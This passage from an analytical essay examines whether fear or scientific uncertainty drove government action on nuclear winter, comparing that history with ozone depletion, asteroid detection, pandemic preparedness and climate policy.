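| **Large war, pessimistic assumptions** | 10,000 megatons | 16,160 | Smoke from city centres, and dust |

Even the mildest of these simulated wars temporarily cooled the Northern Hemisphere's land by roughly 10°C, about the difference between an ice age and the present. The main scenario produced much more cooling. Sagan wrote that a fall of 12 to 15°C would be enough to wipe out American wheat and corn.

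The smallest war surprised him most, because it used only 0.8% of the world's strategic arsenals but reduced daylight to a few percent of normal. He inferred a "very rough threshold" at which a few hundred explosions over cities, or about 100 million tonnes of smoke released at once, would severely change the climate, while anything much smaller would do little. He concluded that the two governments should cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size, so that they could not cross the threshold even if they fought.

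Nobody knew where that threshold lay, and the group's estimate of the smoke depended heavily on guesses. The amount of smoke is the burned area multiplied by the material that burns on each square centimetre and by the share of it that rises as smoke. For the main case, the group assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities would burn, at 10 grams per square centimetre, and that 1.1% would become smoke, which gives about 13 million tonnes. For suburbs they assumed 230,000 square kilometres, 1.5 grams and 3.6%, which adds another 124 million. The total is well above 100 million tonnes. But if burning suburbs gave off smoke at the same 1.1% rate as inner cities, the total would be only 51 million tonnes and, leaving aside the dust, the same war would fall below the threshold.

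The climate model was crude too. It was one-dimensional, meaning that it followed smoke and dust up and down a single column of air and left out the winds that would spread them sideways. Sagan told his readers this and estimated that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, so that a fall of 40°C would become one of 30°C. He ignored this correction in the rest of the article to leave "a small margin of safety". He also ignored two effects that might have made the darkness last longer. He warned that such calculations could never be an assured forecast because nobody could test them by experiment.

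### Publicity before publication

Sagan presented the findings to the public in *Parade* on 30 October 1983, almost eight weeks before *Science* published them. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished he had only a ghost story for Halloween, according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Beard and Bronson think going to the public first caused more controversy than the modelling did, although they add that critics considered the modelling primitive even then.

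The complaint is only partly fair, because the group had presented its findings in detail to almost 100 scientists at a meeting in April. The group also faced pressures in the other direction. Three of the five researchers worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its director was "evidently terrified" of antagonising the Reagan administration, according to a Sagan biographer quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, but Sagan talked him out of his objections.

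Sagan's campaign was an unusual securitizing move. He said that humanity's survival was at stake and called for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, but he held no office and asked for no emergency powers. Soviet research also helped his case. The climate scientist Alan Robock told Science Friday that Soviet researchers had published the same result a week before TTAPS, and he agreed with the presenter that this meant people could not dismiss it as one country's propaganda.

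### Milder forecasts and two treaties

Researchers with better models soon found less cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*, based on models that included winds and oceans, and people began to talk of a "nuclear autumn". Michael MacCracken, who worked on global models, told Retro Report that smoke affected the climate in those models, but that "we didn't get anything like the result that Sagan was getting".

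A milder forecast could still be worrying, since Sagan had pointed out that a cooling of just 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large studies of the later 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions but supported the general view that a war between the superpowers would be catastrophic for the climate.

Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, after the reappraisal. It banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the two countries removed 2,692 of them. The journalist Andrew Revkin told The World (2016) that by the time the science became more moderate, the idea of nuclear winter "kind of already did the job".

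But the treaty's central proposal predated the theory. Reagan had proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up their intermediate-range land-based missiles, two years before *Parade* published an article on nuclear winter. The START talks began in 1982. In November 1983, three weeks after Sagan's announcement in Washington, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because American missiles were arriving in Western Europe. So the months when nuclear winter was newest and most frightening were among the worst for arms control. Negotiations resumed in 1985.

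The size of the cuts doesn't fit the theory well either. Beard and Bronson say START eventually led to the removal of about 80% of nuclear weapons. Sagan counted about 18,000 strategic warheads in the two arsenals in 1983. An 80% cut would leave 3,600, still many more than the few hundred he thought could cause a nuclear winter. *Extinction of the human species*, a paper from 2025, puts the world's total at about 12,500 warheads, down from over 70,000 in the 1980s. Negotiators trying to make a nuclear winter impossible would have needed to cut much further. A defender of Beard and Bronson could answer that fear of a nuclear winter made leaders want an agreement, and that diplomats then settled for the cuts they could get. That is possible, but then the treaties themselves are weak evidence, and the case has to rest on what people thought at the time.

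### A public that was already afraid

Many people were alarmed about nuclear war before they heard that it might cause a nuclear winter. In June 1982, as many as a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*, which argued that a nuclear war could end the human species, had come out earlier that year. Beard and Bronson acknowledge in a note that Schell's very influential work did not depend on the nuclear winter theory.

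It would be hard to isolate the theory's effect even with good polls from before and after October 1983. On 20 November, three weeks after the *Parade* article, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. People who became more frightened that autumn may have been reacting to the film.

The theory also did nothing to relieve the helplessness that Schuman and his colleagues found. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that most people put nuclear war out of their minds "since there seems nothing we can do about it", and he thought policymakers must be tempted to do the same. He added that officials had another reason to resist the findings, because people could take them as a rebuke to everyone who had helped build the arsenals.

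Nuclear winter may have turned some people against missile defence, as Beard and Bronson claim, but Congress kept funding the programme, which lasted until 1993.

### What Gorbachev said

The evidence is better for the Soviet side, though the most quoted piece of it is the weakest. Beard and Bronson quote Gorbachev as telling Reagan in 1988 that Sagan was "a major influence on ending [nuclear] proliferation", citing a 2017 Smithsonian Magazine article. In the article, the words are the journalist's paraphrase, written almost thirty years after the meeting. Gorbachev may well have said something of the kind, but only a record of the meeting could show what it was. He would also have said it after signing the INF Treaty, and leaders at summits often compliment each other's citizens.

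Gorbachev's own statements are stronger evidence. He told Salon in 2000 that Russian and American models had shown that a nuclear winter would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that this knowledge was "a great stimulus to us". The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had testified that the findings increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race.

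He also had other reasons. In an interview with Der Spiegel (2015), he said that he had made disarmament the highest priority of Soviet foreign policy because relations with the West would otherwise reach a dead end. When the interviewer asked about the Soviet Union's financial troubles, he agreed that the economic burden of the arms race "did indeed play a role". He then spoke of the danger to all humanity and of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

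Gorbachev had all of these reasons to disarm, and an interview given long afterwards cannot show whether he would have acted differently without one of them. Chernobyl cannot explain the test moratorium, which began the summer before the accident, but the cost of the arms race and the wish for better relations could. Minutes of Politburo meetings in 1985 would be much better evidence, particularly if someone brought up the climate while arguing for the moratorium.

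If the theory influenced Gorbachev, it did so in the way Sears would expect, because in both interviews he described nuclear war as a threat to everyone, not just to his own country. By his own account, the models heightened his sense of danger, so the episode is also consistent with the claim that insecurity moves governments. Calculations would have made a leader feel less secure without any disaster.

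### Hawks, doves and NATO

American strategists mostly used nuclear winter to support what they already wanted. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* (Rueter and Kalil, 1991) found that "hawks" cited it in favour of limited nuclear strikes, newer and less environmentally damaging weapons, and missile defence. "Doves" cited the same findings in favour of arms control, disarmament or a simple policy of mutual deterrence. A third group, which the paper calls the pragmatic centre, was more flexible.

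Both sides could do this because the theory shows that burning many cities would be disastrous, but not how to avoid burning them. A general who accepts every number in TTAPS could still conclude that he needs smaller, more accurate warheads or a defense against the other side's missiles.

The Reagan administration drew that kind of conclusion. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan wondered what a whole nuclear war would do if a single volcano could cancel a summer. (He meant the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which Sagan had also cited.) But according to the historian Lawrence Badash, the White House claimed that it was already preventing a nuclear winter by building up its forces. Badash, quoted at length in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* (Pielke, 2022), concluded that "scientists thereby failed in their goal of political action".

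The effect on military plans seems to have been small. Some analysts had suggested changes in response to nuclear winter, but Rueter and Kalil note that the Pentagon did not adopt them. It still wanted missiles with large warheads, such as the MX, and its plans still called for attacks on cities. Rueter and Kalil also list several important books on nuclear strategy from 1989 and 1990 that do not discuss nuclear winter, including the memoir of Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary who had sent Congress a report on the subject in 1985.

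In Europe, officials tried to limit attention to nuclear winter. According to Turchetti's *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* (2022), Crutzen wanted to bring research on the subject into NATO's science programme, but the physicist Robert Chabbal secretly blocked him because he worried about its effect on the alliance's deterrence policy. NATO officials avoided comment on the theory and funded other studies that made the environmental effects of a nuclear war look smaller. Meanwhile, scientists at a seminar in Erice, Sicily, cast doubt on the predictions. The American defence department endorsed the seminar's conclusions and presented missile defence as an answer to nuclear winter.

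Turchetti takes this as evidence that officials pick the science that suits their policies. It also suggests that they thought the theory could do real damage to those policies, since otherwise they would have had little reason to obstruct it. Tobacco companies' spending to create doubt about the science similarly suggests that they saw it as a threat. But the officials may have overestimated the threat to their policies, and NATO kept its nuclear weapons.

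### What each side did with the uncertainty

The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, was Sagan's best-known opponent. Ross writes that Teller argued scientists were too uncertain to know what would happen after a nuclear war, but did not directly deny that it could cool the planet. Teller also called Sagan a "propagandizer".

Teller and Sagan could have agreed about how uncertain the science was and still disagreed about what to do, because they had different decisions in mind. Sagan argued that even a perfectly successful American first strike could ruin the United States, if smoke from Soviet cities destroyed its harvests. For a president considering such a strike, a 20% chance of famine at home is a very strong reason not to launch, so uncertainty favours restraint. But if the question is whether to give up thousands of weapons, an official who thinks they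 keep the peace can reply that it would be reckless to do so based on a one-dimensional model, and that the same 20% chance is a reason to fund a better one.

Governments in the 1980s faced the second question, and the work that followed fits the argument about uncertainty and delay. Agencies in the United States and elsewhere paid for large studies. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, subtitled its report on nuclear winter *Uncertainties Surround the Long-Term Effects of Nuclear War*. Then the Cold War ended, and most scientists and officials lost interest in the subject for nearly two decades. This may have been mostly because a large nuclear war had become less likely, which is a reasonable explanation for paying it less attention.

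Nuclear winter is a difficult case for the view that stronger evidence is more persuasive. It drew the most attention in late 1983, when the models were crudest and their results most frightening. As the models improved, they predicted less harm and officials found the subject easier to set aside, although a war would still have been a catastrophe.

### The National Academies report

University scientists returned to the subject from 2007, starting with smaller wars such as one between India and Pakistan. *Extinction of the human species* cites one of their estimates, by Xia and colleagues, that over 2 billion people could die after a war between those two countries and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, expects fires to produce and spread much less soot, and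 therefore predicts less severe effects.

In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to assess the research. Their report, published in June 2025 and summarised by Ross, divided the problem into six steps: how a war might be fought, the fires, the rise of the smoke, the change in climate, the effects on ecosystems, and the effects on people. The committee found broad agreement that the whole planet will cool substantially if a great deal of soot reaches the upper atmosphere. Studies conflict on whether that much soot would get there, and the committee concluded that too much was uncertain to say how a given war would affect the climate or society.

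This is roughly where the argument stood in 1983, when the result depended on how much smoke a burning suburb gives off. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who worked on the report, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in May 2026 that the study had made her realise how much depends on the material available to burn and on how the smoke rises. She also discussed the report's omission of radioactive fallout, a major limitation.

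Ross thinks the scientists' employers explain much of the disagreement. University researchers tend to find severe cooling, while researchers at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it, and he says the laboratories would gain from a policy that keeps a first strike possible. His complaint that the laboratories don't collaborate with outside researchers, who learn of their work from conferences and publications, is fair. But university scientists who want disarmament also have a preferred answer, as Ross more or less admits when he writes that neither side was politically neutral in the 1980s. A modeller's employer therefore can't settle physical questions such as how high the smoke would rise.

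A United Nations panel will report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war. According to Ross, China was the only nuclear-armed state that voted for the study, and the United States abstained. The study is the least demanding response to uncertainty, since it commits nobody to disarm, but most of the governments that could cause a nuclear winter still did not support it.

Many researchers now study limited nuclear wars that might be too small to cause a nuclear winter. In the *Bulletin*'s 2026 series, the editors asked whether this work makes the use of nuclear weapons more likely, and whether it is morally acceptable. Sagan's threshold creates this problem because a military planner could read it as the number of cities that it is safe to burn, although Sagan used it in 1983 to argue for small arsenals. One contributor, Florian Ulrich Jehn, suggested that countries with no nuclear weapons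 and no say in their use prepare their food supplies for a nuclear winter, which they can start doing without waiting for anyone to disarm.

### Worst cases and the climate

Kemp and colleagues brought up nuclear winter because they wanted scientists to study the worst that climate change could do, including the collapse of societies and human extinction. They argued that researchers had neglected warming of 3°C or more, and that uncertainty "should motivate precaution and vigilance, not complacency". Roger Pielke, a political scientist who has long written about how governments use science, objected to the idea that such research would compel action. He called that idea a seductive story that is "not exactly how things work in the real world". He thinks scientists who choose their research for its political effect will turn science into marketing, and he doubts they will get the policy they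 want.

The only historical evidence in Pielke's post is the Badash passage about the Reagan administration. It is good evidence that the theory did not change American strategy, but not evidence against Gorbachev's statement that the models were a stimulus to him. Kemp and colleagues did not distinguish between the American government, the Soviet government and the public, so they claim more in their single sentence than the record supports.

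*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), a formal letter by Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, left out nuclear winter and gave examples of alarm that did harm. It cited the predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which turned out to be wrong but contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. The biologist Paul Ehrlich co-wrote *The Population Bomb*, the best-known of those warnings, and in 1983 helped Sagan organise the Washington conference on nuclear winter. The same kind of campaign, with some of the same people, could therefore encourage either disarmament or coercion.

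In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that studying extreme risks does not automatically lead to dictatorial policies. They returned to their example of nuclear winter, saying that models of it had "empowered bottom-up and multilateral disarmament efforts". They also recommended that citizens deliberate together about such risks, as a safeguard against dangerous responses. The reply answers the letter quite well, since nobody used nuclear winter to justify coercing the public, but it adds no evidence that the models brought about disarmament.

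The two sides also disagreed about how to combine probabilities. Kemp and colleagues listed five places where things could go wrong, from emissions to the way societies respond, and supposed that each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. Pielke said they should have multiplied the five chances together, which gives one in ten billion. That would be right if a catastrophe required all five failures, but Kemp and colleagues had assumed that any one was enough. Nuclear winter is closer to the case Pielke described, because the war, the fires and the rising soot must all happen. But the steps are far from independent, and once a large war has begun, none of the later ones has a probability as low as 1%.

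Even the critics agreed that scientists should study extreme and interacting climate risks, which was the main request in the original paper. Kemp and colleagues also said that this research would galvanise people. A post on the University of Hamburg blog Climate Matters suggests that this claim unfortunately drew attention away from the request and restarted an old quarrel about whether frightening people works.

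## Ozone, asteroids, pandemics and climate compared

Nuclear winter was both uncertain and frightening, and no nuclear power wanted the obvious remedy, so its history can't show which of these factors mattered most. Ozone depletion, asteroid strikes, pandemics and climate change differ in how frightening and uncertain they are and how unwelcome their remedies are. Comparing them gives some idea of how much each factor affects what governments do.

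### A treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) after they are released. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans and refrigerators because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, CFCs survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy large numbers of ozone molecules.

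American companies and their customers began to give up CFC sprays before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other large companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed a phase-out. Households could easily take this precaution by buying a different deodorant. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its prediction of ozone loss from over 10% to between 2 and 4%. Public interest had already waned, and the pressure to regulate other uses of CFCs now eased too.

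Twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which committed them to cooperate on research but not to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Benedick testified in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the scientists had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their software rejected such low readings as errors.

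Treaty talks began in December 1986, and on 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the argument for the treaty rested on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the populated middle latitudes. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, since their models had not predicted it and it might have had natural causes.

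Benedick also maintained that the negotiators deliberately set the ozone hole aside. Edward Parson, a historian of ozone policy, found that all the records of the talks fit this account. The negotiators had a good tactical reason to do so, because a treaty based on the hole could have collapsed if it had turned out to be natural.

But the delegates had all seen it. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international ozone assessment, showed them the hole in brightly coloured satellite maps. One delegate later compared this to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. *The New York Times* had printed one of the maps in November 1985, and television news showed animated versions. Litfin (1994), in *Ozone Discourses*, stressed the role of "knowledge brokers" in carrying the science to policymakers, and thought the hole had created "a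 sense of crisis".

Both accounts can be true, because the negotiators seem to have excluded the ozone hole from their official reasoning while feeling more threatened because of it. That would fit the claim that insecurity drives governments to act, but the evidence that negotiators felt this way comes mostly from what participants remembered years later. Press coverage of ozone was modest compared with coverage of the Chernobyl accident or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The Vienna Convention had also put governments on the way to a protocol before anyone outside a small group of scientists knew about the hole.

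### Why DuPont changed sides

The American company DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs. For over a decade it asked governments to wait for better science, much as the tobacco companies had. In a position statement of September 1986, DuPont supported international limits. It still saw no immediate hazard, but said the scientific questions could take decades to resolve and cited the "existing inability of science to specify a safe long-term growth-rate".

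The statement is strong evidence that uncertainty leads to precaution only if it is read alone. The science had been uncertain since 1974, and DuPont had previously treated this as a reason to wait, so something else must have changed. The company's own scientists had just calculated that growing production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tried. One of its managers also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted decisively to prevent them, and Maxwell and Briscoe show that the company had a commercial reason to want international rules.

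The collapse of the aerosol market had left American producers with too many factories and low profits. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. But nobody would buy them while the cheaper CFCs were legal, so a treaty would create the market. Smith (1998) adds that DuPont then lobbied to strengthen the agreement, and Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes a similar move from opposition to support among the leading chemical firms.

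European producers took longer to accept controls. They had kept their aerosol customers and gained market share from the Americans. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick recalled finding one of its official instructions drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Europeans faced much the same danger as Americans, so it cannot explain why their governments disagreed. Greater public fear in America might explain a little of the disagreement, since the American press covered ozone more heavily.

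The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gives most weight to national costs and benefits. The United States expected to gain from controlling CFCs even if no other country did so. *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008) summarises his comparison with Britain. The United States led on ozone but resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain was reluctant about ozone but supported those limits. It would be hard to explain this by saying that one nation is more easily frightened than the other.

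A guest post on Pielke's blog (2012) disputes Sunstein's account. Timing is a problem for Sunstein's account, because the United States had joined the countries pressing for international controls by 1983, well before the talks on the protocol. But a favourable calculation may have helped keep the Reagan administration behind the treaty when some of its officials objected late in the talks.

National self-interest may also explain why ozone diplomacy succeeded where the groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments failed. Nobody had known where the ozone threshold was, because chlorine over Antarctica had risen from 0.6 to about two parts per billion with no visible effect before the ozone collapsed. In the experiments, not knowing the threshold made it profitable to let others contribute, but a country that gains from acting alone has no reason to leave action to others.

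Two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, scientists announced high chlorine levels and the worst Antarctic ozone loss so far, and in March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs were responsible. DuPont said that month that it would stop making them. An environmental lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all." Governments later extended the treaty from eight chemicals to more than 90. Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call the ozone layer the only planetary system that humans have endangered and then started to restore.

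Governments did more after the question was settled, whereas they should have lost some of their urgency if uncertainty had been their main reason to act. But the better evidence was also more alarming, and it arrived just as the substitutes were becoming available, so the later history doesn't show how much of the response was due to insecurity and how much to lower costs.

### Looking for asteroids

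The asteroid case involves far less money. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues found unusual amounts of iridium in rock from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare on Earth but common in asteroids, so they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had killed the dinosaurs. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. A NASA workshop in 1992 proposed a network of telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build, but Congress did not pay for it.

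In July 1994 fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. That same week a House committee voted to have NASA plan a catalogue of all large comets and asteroids near Earth. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding, within ten years, 90% of near-Earth objects more than one kilometre across.

Scientists learned very little from the comet about the chance that something would hit the Earth, but everyone could watch an impact. This makes it one of the better examples of action following a fright that added little evidence. But the action was small. NASA's annual spending on the search rose from about $1 million to a few million, and no industry had any reason to object.

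NASA reached the goal a few years late. In 2005 Congress gave it a much harder one, to find 90% of the objects over 140 metres by 2020, and NASA had found fewer than half by then. NEO Surveyor, the space telescope designed to reach that target, will cost more than $1 billion. In *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), NASA expected to launch it no earlier than September 2027. So Congress was slow to pay for the remedy once it became expensive, even though nobody opposed it.

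Asteroid 2024 YR4 later showed what officials do when a particular object might hit the Earth. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024 and soon found that it could strike on 22 December 2032. The estimates are NASA's, and the June 2025 figure and the final result come from *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026).

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
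| --- | --- | --- |
| Early February 2025 | 2.3% | Not given |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% | 1% |
| 24 February 2025 | 0.004% | 1.7% |
| June 2025 | Negligible | 4.3% |
| After observations in February 2026 | None | None |

The 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%, and ESA (2025) explained that such a rise is normal. Suppose an asteroid could be anywhere on a line 1.27 million kilometres long when it crosses the Earth's path, with every position equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. The chance falls to zero if further observations shorten the line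 so that it no longer includes the Earth.

The astronomers learn more at every step, but the probability triples before it disappears, so a newspaper reader could easily become more frightened while the uncertainty is shrinking.

Following a procedure more than a decade old, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning two days after the estimated impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 passed 1% on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Astronomers then obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts the asteroid's width at about 61 metres, enough to devastate a local area but not to threaten civilisation.

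The asteroid episode strongly supports the view that uncertainty leads to action. Officials did not need to feel afraid, because they had agreed in advance what to do at a 1% probability of impact. But they only warned each other and observed the asteroid more closely, which imposed almost no burden on anyone. The episode does not show whether governments would have paid for a mission to deflect the asteroid if the probability had kept rising.

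### Disasters, relief and preparation

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how disasters change what governments pay attention to. He called a disaster a focusing event if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event gives people who already wanted a new policy a chance to push for it. Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but it passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska.

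The comet that hit Jupiter came close to being a focusing event, although it hurt nobody. The ozone hole fits the term less well, because it had been growing for years before anyone noticed. Birkland also found that attention alone often changes little. Earthquakes led to more lasting policy than hurricanes did, partly because a community of engineers and scientists was ready with proposals.

Attention after a disaster may also favour the wrong spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending in 3,141 US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself over time, so that they would not confuse the effects of spending with permanent differences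 between counties.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but, on average, not for preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness reduced disaster damage by more than $7 within one election cycle, and by about $15 in total. Dupuy's complaint that nobody thanks the prophet whose disaster never happens therefore has some statistical support.

Why voters behave this way is less clear. Relief mostly goes to individuals, who may be grateful for the money. A levee benefits everyone a little, and by the time it holds back a flood, the president who paid for it may have left office. Voters also cannot see how bad the flood would have been without it. None of these explanations requires voters to have forgotten their fear.

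Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that Americans with more exposure to natural disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than others. This counts against the simplest form of the claim that insecurity drives political action, because people who have been through a fire or a hurricane have more reason than most to feel insecure. The bigger obstacle seemed to be that people did not know how much preparedness saves.

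### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Experts warned of a pandemic repeatedly before 2020. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel that the World Health Organization and the World Bank had set up, said that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. It complained that governments went through "a cycle of panic and neglect". The same year American officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary influenza from China that killed 586,000 Americans, and found that they were unsure who was in charge. The main uncertainties were when the pandemic would come and which virus would cause it.

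These warnings led to plans and exercises but little money. In March 2020, Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency funds. Three weeks later it approved about $2.2 trillion, mostly to support people and businesses while the economy was shut down. Governments around the world closed schools and told people to stay at home.

In early 2020, people were frightened and knew very little about the coronavirus, so we can't separate the effects of fear and uncertainty. The danger had also changed. In 2019 a pandemic was a possibility in any given year, but by March 2020 one was killing thousands of people a week, so even a government that only compared expected losses would have spent far more.

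The following years are more informative, because the timing and cause of the next pandemic were about as uncertain as they had been in 2019. What changed was how threatened people felt. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who called the coronavirus a major threat to public health fell from 67% in July 2020 to 20% in February 2024. That was reasonable, since vaccines and earlier infections had made the disease less deadly. (Pew asked about this coronavirus, and people may have worried more about a new one.)

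Support for preparation faded even sooner. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Congress provided far less, and in March 2022 it dropped $15.6 billion for COVID-19 from a spending bill. That December it passed a law that reorganised preparedness and created a new White House office, at very little cost. If these votes are a fair guide, American politicians had lost their willingness to fund large preparations within two years of the first lockdowns.

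Another explanation, besides forgetting, is that many people had come to see school closures and vaccine mandates as a threat to their livelihoods or their freedom. They still felt insecure, but about the government's response. This insecurity also affected policy. In August 2025, the US health department began to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus. In January 2026, the United States left the WHO.

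International negotiations on a pandemic treaty continued after the fear had faded. Governments agreed in December 2021 to draft a treaty, missed their deadline in May 2024, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions. The agreement covers prevention and the sharing of vaccines and technology, but gives the WHO no authority to order lockdowns. Governments left the hardest question, how countries will share dangerous pathogens and the benefits of research on them, to an annex they still had to negotiate. No country could ratify the agreement until governments adopted the annex.

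The agreement suggests that frightened governments can start a process that continues after people calm down. But the negotiators left the part that most divided rich and poor countries until last, when their governments faced less public pressure to settle it than they would have in 2021.

Voters may support preparedness without demanding it. *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,012 New Zealanders. Two thirds wanted the government to make specific plans for dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, 60% wanted a dedicated agency, and only 8 to 15% were opposed. Opinion hardly differed between left and right, and trust in scientists was the best predictor of support. Yet the country remained poorly prepared. People can express support in a survey without voting against a minister who does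 nothing, and the researchers did not ask them what they would give up to pay for the plans.

### Climate change and the price of acting

Scientists became steadily more certain that human activity was changing the climate. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the research for governments, found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it called human activity the likely main cause of recent warming, in 2007 the very likely main cause, and in 2013 the extremely likely main cause. In 2021 it wrote that human influence was "unequivocal". Over the same period, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes to more than 37 billion.

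Scientists are still uncertain about the worst outcomes. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this makes climate change more of a catastrophic risk. Suppose that harm follows a bell curve around an expected value of 4, and that anything above 8 is a global catastrophe. If the standard deviation is 1, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 30,000. If it is 2, the chance is about 1 in 44, although the expected harm is the same. (This depends on the expected value lying below the threshold. If experts already expected a catastrophe, more uncertainty would make it less likely.)

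Baum's argument is a good reason for governments to act, but few seem to have acted on it. In the early 1990s, when the science was weakest, governments produced the IPCC's early reports and signed a framework convention with no binding cuts. Uncertainty often leads to precautions like these, which demand little of governments. More ambitious climate policies came later, when scientists were much more certain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty drove action.

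The insecurity claim fits the evidence only somewhat better. In March 2025 a record 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming would seriously threaten them in their lifetime. In a European Union survey that year, 85% called climate change a serious problem. Yet in January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 Congress cut back many clean energy subsidies.

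In the claim's defense, the voters who felt threatened were mostly Democrats, and the party in power depended on other voters. This improves the claim, since a government need not respond to people who will never vote for it. But then a poll average is weak evidence of what a government will do, and researchers would have to identify the voters it depends on before they look at the policy.

Cost explains more of the delay in acting on climate change. Cutting emissions means replacing most of the world's energy supply, and fossil fuel companies had the means to delay this by exploiting doubts about the science. The price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s, and governments became more willing to promote them. The International Energy Agency expected the world to invest $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, twice as much as in fossil fuels. The United Nations Environment Programme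 estimated that year that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

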